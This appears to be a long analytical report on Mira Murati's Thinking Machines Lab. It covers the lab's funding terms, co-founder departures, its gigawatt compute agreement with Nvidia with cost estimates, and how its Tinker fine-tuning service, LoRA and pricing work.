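Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, who had just seen a similar arrangement in another deal, told Garfinkle that such terms solved a real problem, because investors gain board seats with each round until they outnumber the founders. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures could see why an investor would accept them. A company like Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars for the team in an acqui-hire, which means hiring a company's staff without buying the company. Investors could then expect their money back in the worst case, and they also had a chance of owning part of the next Google.

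Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a founder who wins every vote leaves the other directors with no real say in when to sell. His objection weakens Butler's argument, because investors can recover their money through a deal only if Murati agrees.

### What a few percent can decide

Nvidia's new shares would give it almost no voting power. If the founding team held 30 percent of the shares, Nvidia's 5.6 percent would carry about 0.2 percent of the votes. Nvidia could not use those votes to elect a director, remove Murati or force a sale.

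Small shareholders often have other rights. Holders of preferred shares usually vote separately on changes that would hurt them, such as issuing new shares that rank ahead of theirs. If the new round creates its own class of shares and Nvidia buys half of it, Nvidia could probably block a change that needed that class's approval. In Delaware, where most venture-backed companies incorporate, holders of at least 2 percent of an unlisted public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to weigh the public benefit.

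None of these rights would let Nvidia tell the lab which chips to buy.

Founders can lose terms like Murati's in a later round. Garfinkle notes that new investors ask for more conventional rules when a company's performance has been mediocre. No outlet appears to have reported whether the new round would change Murati's terms.

### The attempt at $50 billion

By November 2025 the company was in early talks to raise more money at a valuation of roughly $50 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Murati’s Thinking Machines in Funding Talks at $50 Billion Value*, which excerpts a Bloomberg report. Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* relayed that some of Bloomberg's sources thought the valuation could reach $55 billion or $60 billion. The Information put the raise at up to $5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks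 up to 5 billion dollars*. The money was for research, hiring and compute. The company was also working on a consumer product, possibly a voice assistant.

If the $50 billion was a pre-money valuation, a $5 billion raise would have given new investors 9.1 percent of the company, compared with 11.1 percent at a $40 billion valuation.

On 15 January 2026, the reporter Alex Heath wrote in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, an issue of his newsletter Sources, that the company had been struggling to raise money for a couple of months. People close to the company told him that it lacked a clear product or business strategy. It was not training its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model), and Tinker was its only product.

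Nobody seems to have announced the end of the talks. Forkast dates their collapse to early 2026, while The Next Web wrote only that the talks did not close.

### Who left, and where they went

The staff was at first hard to hire away. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered to buy the company, and when Murati refused he approached more than a dozen of its employees, according to Reuters. Meta offered the co-founder Andrew Tulloch a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch turned it down, and none of his colleagues left either, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*. A Meta spokesman called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said Meta was not interested in buying the company. The Information reported that Murati sent staff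 a flattering article about the refusals but warned them not to gloat, because they had not yet built a product.

Tulloch went to Meta that October after all, for what the company called personal reasons. These are the best-known departures since then:

| Date | Person | Role | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | Meta |
| January 2026 | Barret Zoph | Co-founder and chief technology officer | OpenAI |
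| January 2026 | Luke Metz | Co-founder | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Sam Schoenholz | Founding researcher | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | Joshua Gross | Founding engineer, worked on Tinker | Meta |
| July 2026 | Lilian Weng | Co-founder | OpenAI |

Zoph has since gone to Google, according to The Next Web, and Tulloch resigned from Meta in September 2026 without giving a reason, according to Calcalist (2026).

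In April, The Next Web (2026) counted nine departures from the founding group. Three weeks later, Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) counted 13 from a founding team of 42, or 31 percent. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI. The higher figure is probably more complete, since Business Insider checked LinkedIn profiles and spoke to four sources.

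Those sources gave two main reasons, pay and timing. Some offers to founding staff were worth hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years. Many founding employees were also reaching their "one-year cliff", when employees receive their first block of shares after 12 months with none. After that they could leave without losing all their shares. The cliff probably doesn't explain Tulloch's exit, which came only eight months after the launch.

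The company still grew, from roughly 100 employees in January to more than 150 in May. Its recruits included Soumith Chintala, a creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, who came from Meta and replaced Zoph as chief technology officer.

The departures weakened the seed investors' safety net, which Butler had described. Meta and OpenAI hired the people they wanted individually, and a competitor that hires this way doesn't have to pay the investors anything.

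### Two accounts of Zoph's exit

On Monday 12 January 2026 Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz met Murati. Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, a repost of a New York Times article, describes the three as deeply unhappy with the company's direction. They had urged Murati to strike a deal. Meta had discussed buying the company, and Murati had grown closer to Anthropic's chief executive, but neither had led to a deal. The three also wanted Zoph to have more power over decisions, and Murati responded by asking why he had not been doing his job, according to The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

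Murati fired Zoph that Wednesday and announced it at an all-hands meeting. Metz and Schoenholz resigned over Slack during the meeting, The Information reported. OpenAI said the same evening that it had hired all three.

Murati's stated reasons for firing Zoph were poor performance and talking to competitors. She also told staff that the company had fired him for "unethical conduct", according to The Information. WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* cites a source who said that the leadership believed Zoph had committed serious misconduct in 2025, and that Murati dismissed him before she knew he was going to OpenAI. The Journal's sources said the concerns included a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him.

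Zoph told the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving" and had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him. He called any suggestion otherwise false and defamatory. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, told her staff that Zoph had warned Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving. She wrote that the hires had been under way for weeks and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct.

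Both versions of the timing can be true, because Murati could have known on Monday that Zoph might leave but not where he would go. The New York Times reported that he had been talking with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, since October about returning. Outsiders have no good way to determine why she fired him.

The argument over direction probably matters more to an investor. A second source told WIRED that the departures followed long disagreements about the product and the technology. The three men could press for a sale, but Murati's board vote let her refuse one, so their remaining option was to leave.

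### Why the talks failed

No investor appears to have explained publicly why the $50 billion round fell through. The Next Web blames it partly on the departures, which came at a bad time. Several investors told The Information that the January announcement took them completely by surprise. Others were "rattled", according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Two more employees left the day after the announcement, and soon about nine in all, not counting the first three, had joined OpenAI or had offers from it.

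But the company was already struggling to raise money before Murati fired Zoph, so the departures can't be the whole explanation. It was asking for more than four times its July valuation with one product in limited release and no model of its own. Doubts about its plans also outlasted the talks. In May a person familiar with the company said many people were "confused on if they have a plan" (Puck, *The $2B Mira Murati Mystery*, 2026). The most likely explanation is that investors already found the price hard to justify, and the departures gave them a reason to end the talks.

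Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report another theory from a former OpenAI researcher in contact with the lab's staff, who suggested that Simo had seen a chance to hamper the lab's fundraising by hiring prominent people away. This was one person's guess, and the researcher thought the departures were mostly about money.

Kahn and Goldman also point to compute. The largest labs buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, and smaller labs may struggle to get enough for their research. A researcher who can't get enough chips has a good reason to leave for a company that has them, regardless of pay.

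### What had changed by September

When the company returned to investors in September 2026, it had its first model, reported revenue of at least $100 million a year and an agreement for a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Investors could now test the model and estimate the company's sales, though the figure was uncertain. The Nvidia agreement also helped the lab better reassure researchers who worried about compute.

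Its founding team had shrunk, though. Weng left in late July, saying that being a co-founder was hurting her health, and within days The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She was the fourth co-founder to go within a year, and only Murati and John Schulman remained of the original six. If investors were ready to accept a $40 billion valuation after that, the loss of founders alone probably didn't end the earlier talks.

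The price had also fallen by at least 20 percent, and Nvidia was offering about half the money. No investor is known to have offered a similar share in the earlier attempt.

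## The March 2026 agreement for a gigawatt of Nvidia systems

On 10 March 2026, two months after Murati fired Zoph, Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership. The lab is to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia systems that follows Blackwell, to train its models and run its products. The companies hope to start early in 2027. Thinking Machines Lab said the partners would also design systems for training models and running them for users on Nvidia's hardware, and would give businesses and researchers wider access to advanced AI and open models. Nvidia bought shares in the lab at the same time.

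A gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes (Hu, 2026, *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal*). Thinking Machines had about 120 employees and one product at the time. In *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026), Axios said that only the largest AI labs had come near this amount of compute, and saw the deal as a sign that Murati wanted to compete with them.

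### How firm the agreement is

The contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell which parts a court would enforce. Nvidia's investment is the most definite part, because the companies announced it as already made. The lab's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), said it advised on "both the partnership and the investment", so the two were probably separate but related transactions. Neither company has disclosed how much Nvidia invested.

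The terms for the gigawatt of systems are less certain. The companies called the deal a partnership "to deploy" them, but journalists used stronger words. Hu wrote that the lab would "procure" the processors, which suggests a purchase. Axios wrote that the lab had "committed to use" the compute, which could also mean renting it. The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) put the value of the commitment at tens of billions of dollars, but the companies gave no price.

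A binding order for the full gigawatt seems unlikely. In March the lab had raised about $2 billion plus whatever Nvidia had just invested. The systems would have cost many times that, and a seller could not have counted on the lab to pay. The companies more likely agreed on a total and postponed firm orders until the lab had the money and a place to put the systems.

The companies are targeting early 2027 for the first systems and gave no date for completing the gigawatt. The chips should be available, since Nvidia reported in August 2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production, but power and buildings may take longer. A new gigawatt site usually takes more than a year to build, so the first installation will probably be a small part of the total, in a data centre that already exists or is nearly finished.

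The plans for joint design and wider access to models came with no amounts or deadlines. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling with open weights four months later, but the announcement did not oblige it to.

### What a gigawatt costs

Industry executives have said that a gigawatt can cost around $50 billion, according to Hu. A $5 billion round would cover 10 percent of that, and a $6 billion round 12 percent. At that price, the gigawatt would cost more than the company's reported post-money valuation of about $45 billion.

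Other current estimates are similar. Young Liu, chairman of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, put the cost of a one-gigawatt Vera Rubin data centre at up to $47 billion. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the site would hold up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each. If every rack held 72 GPUs, as in Nvidia's NVL72 design, that would be about 256,000 GPUs.

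In August 2025, Huang put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. Nvidia repeated that figure in its 2026 keynote in Taipei, but added that the cost would soon reach $80 billion to $100 billion. CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment* credits the remark to Nvidia's chief scientist, although Huang usually gives these keynotes. At $100 billion per gigawatt, the new round would cover a twentieth of a gigawatt.

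### How much of it goes to Nvidia

Nvidia estimates its revenue per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and about $40 billion for Vera Rubin, according to SiliconANGLE. The amount rises because Nvidia sells more of what goes into the data centre. The Vera Rubin figure covers central processors, GPUs, networking and a new Groq-branded processor for language models.

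Nvidia would therefore receive about 80 percent of a $50 billion project. Foxconn's figures suggest a lower share. Its 3,557 racks would cost about $32 billion, or 69 percent of the $47 billion, and part of that would go to the companies that assemble them. Nvidia's higher figure may include equipment outside the racks, or processors that some customers won't buy.

An investment of $2.5 billion would be about 6 percent of $40 billion in sales. At the 75 percent gross margin Nvidia reported in August, those sales would leave it about $30 billion after the cost of making the systems. Nvidia could lose its whole investment in Thinking Machines Lab and still make far more than that on the hardware.

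That comparison assumes the lab deploys the full gigawatt. The table applies Nvidia's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt to smaller deployments.

| Capacity deployed | Nvidia's sales | The $2.5 billion as a share of those sales |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $4 billion | 63% |
| 250 megawatts | $10 billion | 25% |
| 500 megawatts | $20 billion | 13% |
| 1 gigawatt | $40 billion | 6% |

At 100 megawatts, Nvidia's investment would equal well over half of the resulting sales, though its gross profit of about $3 billion would still slightly exceed the investment. Counting the shares Nvidia bought in 2025 and March 2026 would raise all these percentages by an unknown amount.

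The investment also does not account for all of the sales. The lab already used Nvidia chips and would probably have bought or rented more of them anyway. And while supply is short, Nvidia could have sold the same systems to another customer.

### Paying for it as rent

Thinking Machines Lab doesn't need $50 billion in the bank to use a gigawatt, because it can rent the systems from a cloud or data-centre company that borrows to build the site. The rent has to repay the cost of the site with a return for the lenders and owners, so the annual charge follows the same formula as a mortgage:

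annual payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here *r* is the yearly return and *n* is the number of years over which the owner recovers the cost. Suppose the owner needs a return of 10 percent a year and spends $40 billion on systems, which it expects to be worth nothing after five years, and $10 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. Electricity costs $1.3 billion a year, Foxconn's figure for a Vera Rubin site.

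| Part of the rent | Cost to build | Years to recover it | Charge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia systems | $40 billion | 5 | $10.6 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $10 billion | 20 | $1.2 billion |
| Electricity | None | Paid as used | $1.3 billion |
| Total | $50 billion | | About $13 billion |

The calculation leaves out staff, repairs and the owner's profit beyond the 10 percent. The result depends heavily on how long the systems stay useful. If the owner could spread the systems' cost over seven years, the rent would fall to about $10.7 billion.

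At $13 billion a year, the new $5 billion would cover less than five months of the full gigawatt. But the lab would pay only for capacity it had received. If it used an average of 100 megawatts in the first year and 300 in the second, the rent would be $1.3 billion and then $3.9 billion. The total of $5.2 billion is slightly more than the whole round, before any salaries. The round is large enough to start on the gigawatt, but the lab would need much higher revenue or another raise to finish it.

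Thinking Machines' revenue is still far too low to cover the rent. Renting even 100 megawatts would cost about 3 to 13 times its annual revenue, which is reportedly between $100 million and $500 million.

Deals of this kind are common. Jane Street, the trading firm that also owns shares in Thinking Machines Lab, is to pay the data-centre company Crusoe about $13 billion over five years for AI computing, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. That is about $2.6 billion a year, enough to rent about 200 megawatts at the rate calculated here, although Jane Street may be renting different chips. Much larger developers also rent. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB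 Energy* (2026).

Jane Street and OpenAI are safer tenants than Thinking Machines Lab, though. If a small lab stopped paying after two years, the owner would have aging chips and most of its debt still to repay. Lenders may ask for a large deposit, higher rent or a guarantee from a richer company. *Neoclouds*, by measuredai, describes such guarantees for a cloud company that rents buildings at five sites, with about 1.4 gigawatts of contracted capacity. Google guaranteed the rent at all five so that the landlords could borrow against it.

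No company has publicly offered a guarantee of this kind for Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia has an interest in solving the problem for its customers generally. *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* (Vincent, 2026) describes a $500 billion capital initiative as part of the company's effort to present compute as infrastructure. It isn't known whether any of that money could go to a site for the lab.

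### Who will own and host the systems

Neither company has named an owner, a lender or a data centre for the Vera Rubin systems. Thinking Machines Lab could own them, but at these prices it will more likely rent most of them. It already has contracts with two cloud providers for earlier Nvidia chips.

| Agreement | Systems | Main use | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, March 2026 | Vera Rubin | Training and serving | Not disclosed |
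| Google Cloud, April 2026 | GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Research, training and Tinker | Reportedly single-digit billions of dollars |
| Crusoe, September 2026 | B200 (Blackwell) | Running models for users | $65 million a year |

The lab has been a Google customer since 2025. On 22 April 2026, six weeks after the Nvidia announcement, Google Cloud (2026) said it had signed a new agreement to supply more capacity. Google gave no price, but SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a TechCrunch report that the deal was worth single-digit billions of dollars. In early tests, the lab's training and serving ran twice as fast as on the previous generation of GPUs.

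The lab also wanted Google's network, which can move a model's weights between machines almost instantly. This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. Typically, one group of machines generates the answers while another updates the model. The first group repeatedly needs the updated weights, and a slow network would leave expensive chips idle.

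The Google capacity is probably separate from the gigawatt, because the April announcement covers only GB300 machines. If so, the lab must pay for both, and a Google contract worth several billion dollars could use up much of the money from the new round before the first Vera Rubin system arrives. Google could still plausibly host some of the Vera Rubin systems, because it already runs much of the lab's software.

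The Crusoe contract is much smaller. Crusoe will run Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling models, the lab's fine-tuned models, and two versions of GLM, a family of Chinese open models, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026). The lab supplies the models and sets the requirements, and Crusoe operates the machines and guarantees a level of service. Most of the chips will sit in Crusoe's one-megawatt Spark data centres, according to 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026).

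At the rent calculated above, $65 million a year would pay for about five megawatts of Vera Rubin, or half a percent of the gigawatt. The contract would still take up to 65 percent of the lab's annual revenue if that revenue is near $100 million, the minimum given by TechCrunch's source. Some of the work may be for the lab's own research, since the two companies are also considering using the service to generate synthetic training data.

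### AMD and the choice of supplier

AMD has also owned shares in Thinking Machines Lab since the 2025 seed round. The published terms call for "at least one gigawatt" of Nvidia's systems and don't stop the lab from buying chips from AMD or other suppliers. The contract could still restrict those purchases, as companies rarely publish such terms.

Every large compute agreement the lab has announced uses Nvidia hardware, including the one with Google, which designs its own AI chips and rents them to other developers. The lab evidently prefers Nvidia's chips, perhaps because its software and its customers' models already run well on them.

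The joint design work will probably strengthen that preference. Engineers who tune a training system for one maker's chips have to redo part of the work to use another's, and test again that large jobs finish without errors. After a few years, the lab could find switching too expensive even if the agreement allows it.

AMD's shares in the lab do little to offset this, since they give AMD no say over what the lab buys. AMD is more useful to the lab as an alternative supplier to mention when negotiating prices with Nvidia. The threat of switching is weaker if Nvidia supplies half of the lab's new cash, because the lab then has more to lose by annoying Nvidia. Still, a developer can take Nvidia's money and keep using other suppliers' chips, as Anthropic does.

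### Whether the investment comes with conditions

Nvidia has said little in public about what it asks of the companies it invests in. In November 2025 Kress said that Nvidia would "continue to invest strategically while preserving our disciplined approach to cash flow management", as Fortune (2025) reported. The remark doesn't make clear whether a company must buy Nvidia's products to receive an investment.

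Nvidia's March investment can't have depended on delivery of the systems, because Nvidia had already invested by 10 March 2026, almost a year before the lab was due to install its first Vera Rubin systems. It could have depended on the lab signing the partnership. A link between the two is likely, since the companies announced both on the same day and the same law firm advised on both. Nvidia could still tie the new $2.5 billion to delivery by paying it in stages as the systems arrive.

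On supply, Nvidia told Reuters in September 2025 that it would treat every customer as a top priority, whether or not it owned shares in the company. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Thinking Machines Lab had one product and little revenue when it got a public delivery target for a new generation of systems, at a scale that few companies had ordered. A lab that size would normally struggle to get such a date. Nvidia may have given it one because it was a shareholder, or because it expected the lab to become a large customer, but these reasons are hard to separate when Nvidia is also helping to pay for the lab's growth.

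## Tinker: how the fine-tuning service works and what it charges

Most of Thinking Machines Lab's revenue comes from Tinker, the fine-tuning service it launched on 1 October 2025. Tinker was free at first, and the company planned to start charging by usage within weeks, according to Crouse's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* (2025). The company opened the service to everyone on 12 December, as SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reported.

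### What the customer does and what the service does

A Tinker customer writes a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. The program contains the training data, the method for scoring the model's output and the order of the steps, and it sends requests to Tinker, which does the heavy calculation on its own GPUs and returns the results. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the introduction to the service's documentation, customers can train open models with between one billion and more than a trillion parameters, and can switch models by changing one name in the program.

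The program relies mainly on four calls:

| Call | What Tinker's machines do |
|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Run the training data through the model, measure the error and work out how each trainable parameter should change |
| `optim_step` | Make those changes |
| `sample` | Generate text from the model |
| `save_state` | Store the training so that the customer can resume it later |

Customers decide when to make each call and what happens in between, so researchers can try out training methods of their own.

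### Training on examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and the answers the model should learn to give. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 102* demonstrates this on a small scale, with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and eight example conversations in which an assistant named Tinker Tinker answers questions about the service.

The program first cuts each conversation into tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It gives the answer's tokens a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, so the model learns to write the answers and not the questions. `forward_backward` then runs the examples through the model and calculates the loss, which is high when the model gave the correct tokens a low probability. It also calculates the gradients, which indicate how a small change in each trainable parameter would affect the loss. The parameters don't change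 until the program calls `optim_step`, which adjusts them to lower the loss. The program then repeats both calls.

The loss fell from 2.43 to 0.0009 over 15 rounds, most of which took about two seconds. A loss of 2.43 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 9 percent (e^−2.43), and a loss of 0.0009 means 99.9 percent. When the program called `sample` and asked the model who it was, the model repeated the answer from the training data. The eight examples did not cover saving a checkpoint, a stored copy of the training, and when the program asked about that, the model made up code instead of naming `save_state`. It had memorised the eight answers and learned little else about Tinker, as one would expect from so little data.

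The tutorial then runs nearly the same program on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Each round took about 7.5 seconds.

Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* lists one call that saves a model for use on Tinker and another that saves it for download. Since customers can train a model on Tinker and then run it elsewhere, the lab may earn nothing more from a model that succeeds.

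### Training on scores

Reinforcement learning needs no model answers, only a way to score what the model writes. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 04* trains Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on grade-school mathematics. Each round has five steps:

1. The program saves the current version of the model and loads it for generating text.
2. It calls `sample` to get eight answers to each of 16 problems.
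3. It checks the answers on the customer's computer and gives 1 for a correct number and 0 for anything else.
4. It subtracts the average score of the eight answers from each answer's own score. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Researchers call this difference the advantage.
5. It sends the answers and their advantages to `forward_backward` and then calls `optim_step`. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

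If the model gets all eight answers right or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In the tutorial's run, this happened on at least half the problems in every round. Ten rounds were also too few to make a visible difference. The model got 9 of 128 answers right in the first round and 10 of 128 in the last.

There is a complication in the fifth step, because the model that generated an answer and the model in training can give the same text slightly different probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Importance Sampling* gives the correction, which multiplies each advantage by a ratio:

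corrected advantage = (p ÷ q) × advantage

Here *p* is the probability of the text under the model in training, and *q* is its probability under the model that generated it. If the generating model was twice as likely to produce a piece of text as the model in training, that text counts for half as much. Without this correction, training would slowly drift towards whatever the generating model overproduces.

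### LoRA, and why customers can share a model

Tinker doesn't change the original model's parameters. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of new parameters and trains only those:

W' = W + BA

*W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the large grids of numbers it uses to transform text. If *W* has n rows and n columns, then *B* has n rows and r columns, and *A* has r rows and n columns. Their product *BA* is the same size as *W*, so the two can be added. The number r is the rank, which Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* sets at 32 by default. Some versions of the formula also multiply *BA* by a constant.

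For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the numbers are:

full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters

LoRA at rank 32: (4,096 × 32) + (32 × 4,096) = 262,144 parameters

LoRA therefore trains about 1.6 percent as many parameters. It can't produce every possible change to *W*, because the product of two thin matrices always has a fairly simple structure. Training starts with *B* at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original.

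Because *W* never changes, many customers can share one copy of it. If 100 customers each had their own full version of this matrix, Tinker would have to store about 1.68 billion numbers. With LoRA, it stores one copy of *W* and 100 small pairs of *A* and *B*, known as adapters, for a total of about 43 million numbers. The saving is even larger during training, because training software keeps extra records for every parameter it may change. *LoRA Without Regret*, a Thinking Machines study by John Schulman and colleagues published in September 2025, reports that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. LoRA takes only slightly more chips than running the model.

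Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains how the sharing works. A group of machines holds one base model and repeats the same training cycle. Each cycle can include work on several customers' adapters, so one customer's job keeps the chips busy while another's program is still preparing its next request. The disadvantage is that a customer with little data waits as long for each cycle as one with a lot. A program that waits for the result of `forward_backward` before calling `optim_step` can also take three cycles to do what a better-written one does in one.

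Because customers share machines, the lab can sell training on a trillion-parameter model to someone who has only eight training examples and would never pay for a cluster large enough to hold the model.

### How well LoRA works

*LoRA Without Regret* tested whether training so few parameters reduces a model's quality. Schulman and colleagues trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for every setting, since a badly chosen rate could make either method look worse than it is. For supervised training, they used two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and compared the loss. For reinforcement learning, they used mathematics problems and compared the share of correct answers.

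On small and medium-sized supervised datasets, LoRA at a high enough rank learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The study attributes this to how little information the scores contain. A right-or-wrong score gives the model about one bit per answer, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provides about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters. In supervised training, every token of the answer carries information, so an adapter reaches its capacity much sooner.

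When the dataset was too large for the adapter, the model kept learning with LoRA, but more slowly than with full fine-tuning. In some tests, processing many examples at once also hurt LoRA's results more than those of full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help. Many earlier users had added LoRA only to the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. This gave worse results than adding it to the other large layers, even with the same number of trainable parameters. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, which the researchers could not explain.

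Thinking Machines also calculated the saving in compute. For each token, full fine-tuning does three rounds of calculation with a matrix of N rows and columns: one for the output, one to pass the error back, and one to work out the changes to the matrix. That takes 3N² multiplications. LoRA skips the last round and adds 6NR for the two thin matrices, where R is the rank:

LoRA compute ÷ full compute = (2N² + 6NR) ÷ 3N²

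With N = 4,096 and R = 32, the result is 68 percent.

The lab had an interest in the outcome, because within weeks it launched a service that offers only LoRA. Still, the study describes LoRA's failures in detail and gives enough of the settings for others to repeat the work. Scale is a bigger limitation, since the models in the reinforcement learning tests had about eight billion parameters and the largest on Tinker now has 2.8 trillion.

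Hugging Face has since published *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments with its own training software. Baseten (2025), which sells competing services, trained a model to write up notes from medical appointments. It found that ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, but ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at that size.

That roughly matches the *LoRA Primer*'s rule of thumb that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. Baseten's 30,000 examples had about 1,000 answer tokens each, or 30 million in total. An adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million parameters per unit of rank, so the rule gives a minimum rank of about 10. Baseten may have used a model of another size, so the comparison is only approximate.

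So Tinker's customers probably lose little for most of what companies do with fine-tuning. A company that wants to teach a model a large new body of knowledge has more reason to pay for full fine-tuning, which Tinker doesn't offer.

### Prices

Tinker charges per million tokens, with separate rates for text the model reads, generates and trains on. The table gives some of the rates listed in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* in October 2026. The context is the longest text the model can handle at once, and 64K means about 64,000 tokens.

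| Model | Context | Input | Output | Training | Training on 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32K | $0.195 | $0.60 | $0.44 | $44 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 64K | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $150 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 256K | $0.30 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $300 |
| Inkling | 64K | $1.87 | $4.68 | $5.61 | $561 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64K | $1.65 | $7.50 | $6.60 | $660 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 256K | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $3,200 |

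In reinforcement learning, the customer pays for the answers the model generates as well as for training. Suppose a customer trains Inkling 2 Small on 10,000 problems, with 32 answers to each. If each problem is 200 tokens long and each answer is 2,000, generating the answers costs $640, training costs $1,056 and reading the problems costs about $19. The total is about $1,700, a small expense for a company with a real use for the model.

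One of the lab's own models, Inkling 2 Small, is unusually cheap. Tinker bases its prices for Mixture-of-Experts models on the number of parameters a model uses for each token, called active parameters. Inkling 2 Small and Qwen3.5-397B both have 17 billion active parameters, but training the Qwen model costs more than four times as much. The lab may have found a cheaper way to run its own design, or may be accepting a lower margin to attract customers.

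It was also offering a limited-time 50% discount on most of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Neither company appears to have announced who pays for the discount. The lower price on Tinker gives Nvidia a way to get more developers to build on its models.

At $1.50 per million tokens, the lab would have to sell 67 trillion tokens of training to earn $100 million, the lowest figure reported for its annual revenue. That equals about 667,000 jobs of 100 million tokens each. Developers train today's leading models from scratch on tens of trillions of tokens. At the rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3.1 trillion tokens would be enough, and the lab also charges for generated text. But small experiments can hardly add up to $100 million. The revenue more likely depends on a few customers with very large jobs, on the more expensive models, or on sales not covered by the price list.

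*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) compares these rates with the cost of renting GPUs directly. Huynh wrote it for Beam, which rents out GPUs and so competes with Tinker. It finds Tinker cheap for occasional experiments and for large Mixture-of-Experts models, but two to four times as expensive as rented GPUs for small models. It also reports that the price of training Qwen3-8B rose from $0.40 to $0.44 in July 2026.

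Huynh's estimate suggests that between a quarter and half of Tinker's revenue from small models goes to compute, if the lab pays about the same for chips as other renters. On $100 million of revenue, that would be roughly $25 million to $50 million a year. At about $13 billion a year for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, this would rent only 2 to 4 megawatts. Even if the true figure is several times higher, Tinker's current customers need a very small part of the gigawatt that the lab has agreed to deploy. The rest must be for training the lab's own models or for future growth.

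### Who uses it

Bridgewater, a large American hedge fund, has given the fullest account of a commercial use. Its analysts must pick the few useful items out of a large volume of news and research, and it wanted a model to do the first sorting. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes tests on six such tasks. General models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI matched the judgments of the fund's investors only about half the time when given simple instructions. Instructions written by experts raised the match rate to the mid-70s in percentage terms, and the best result was 78.2 percent. The investors wanted at least 80 percent before they would rely on a system.

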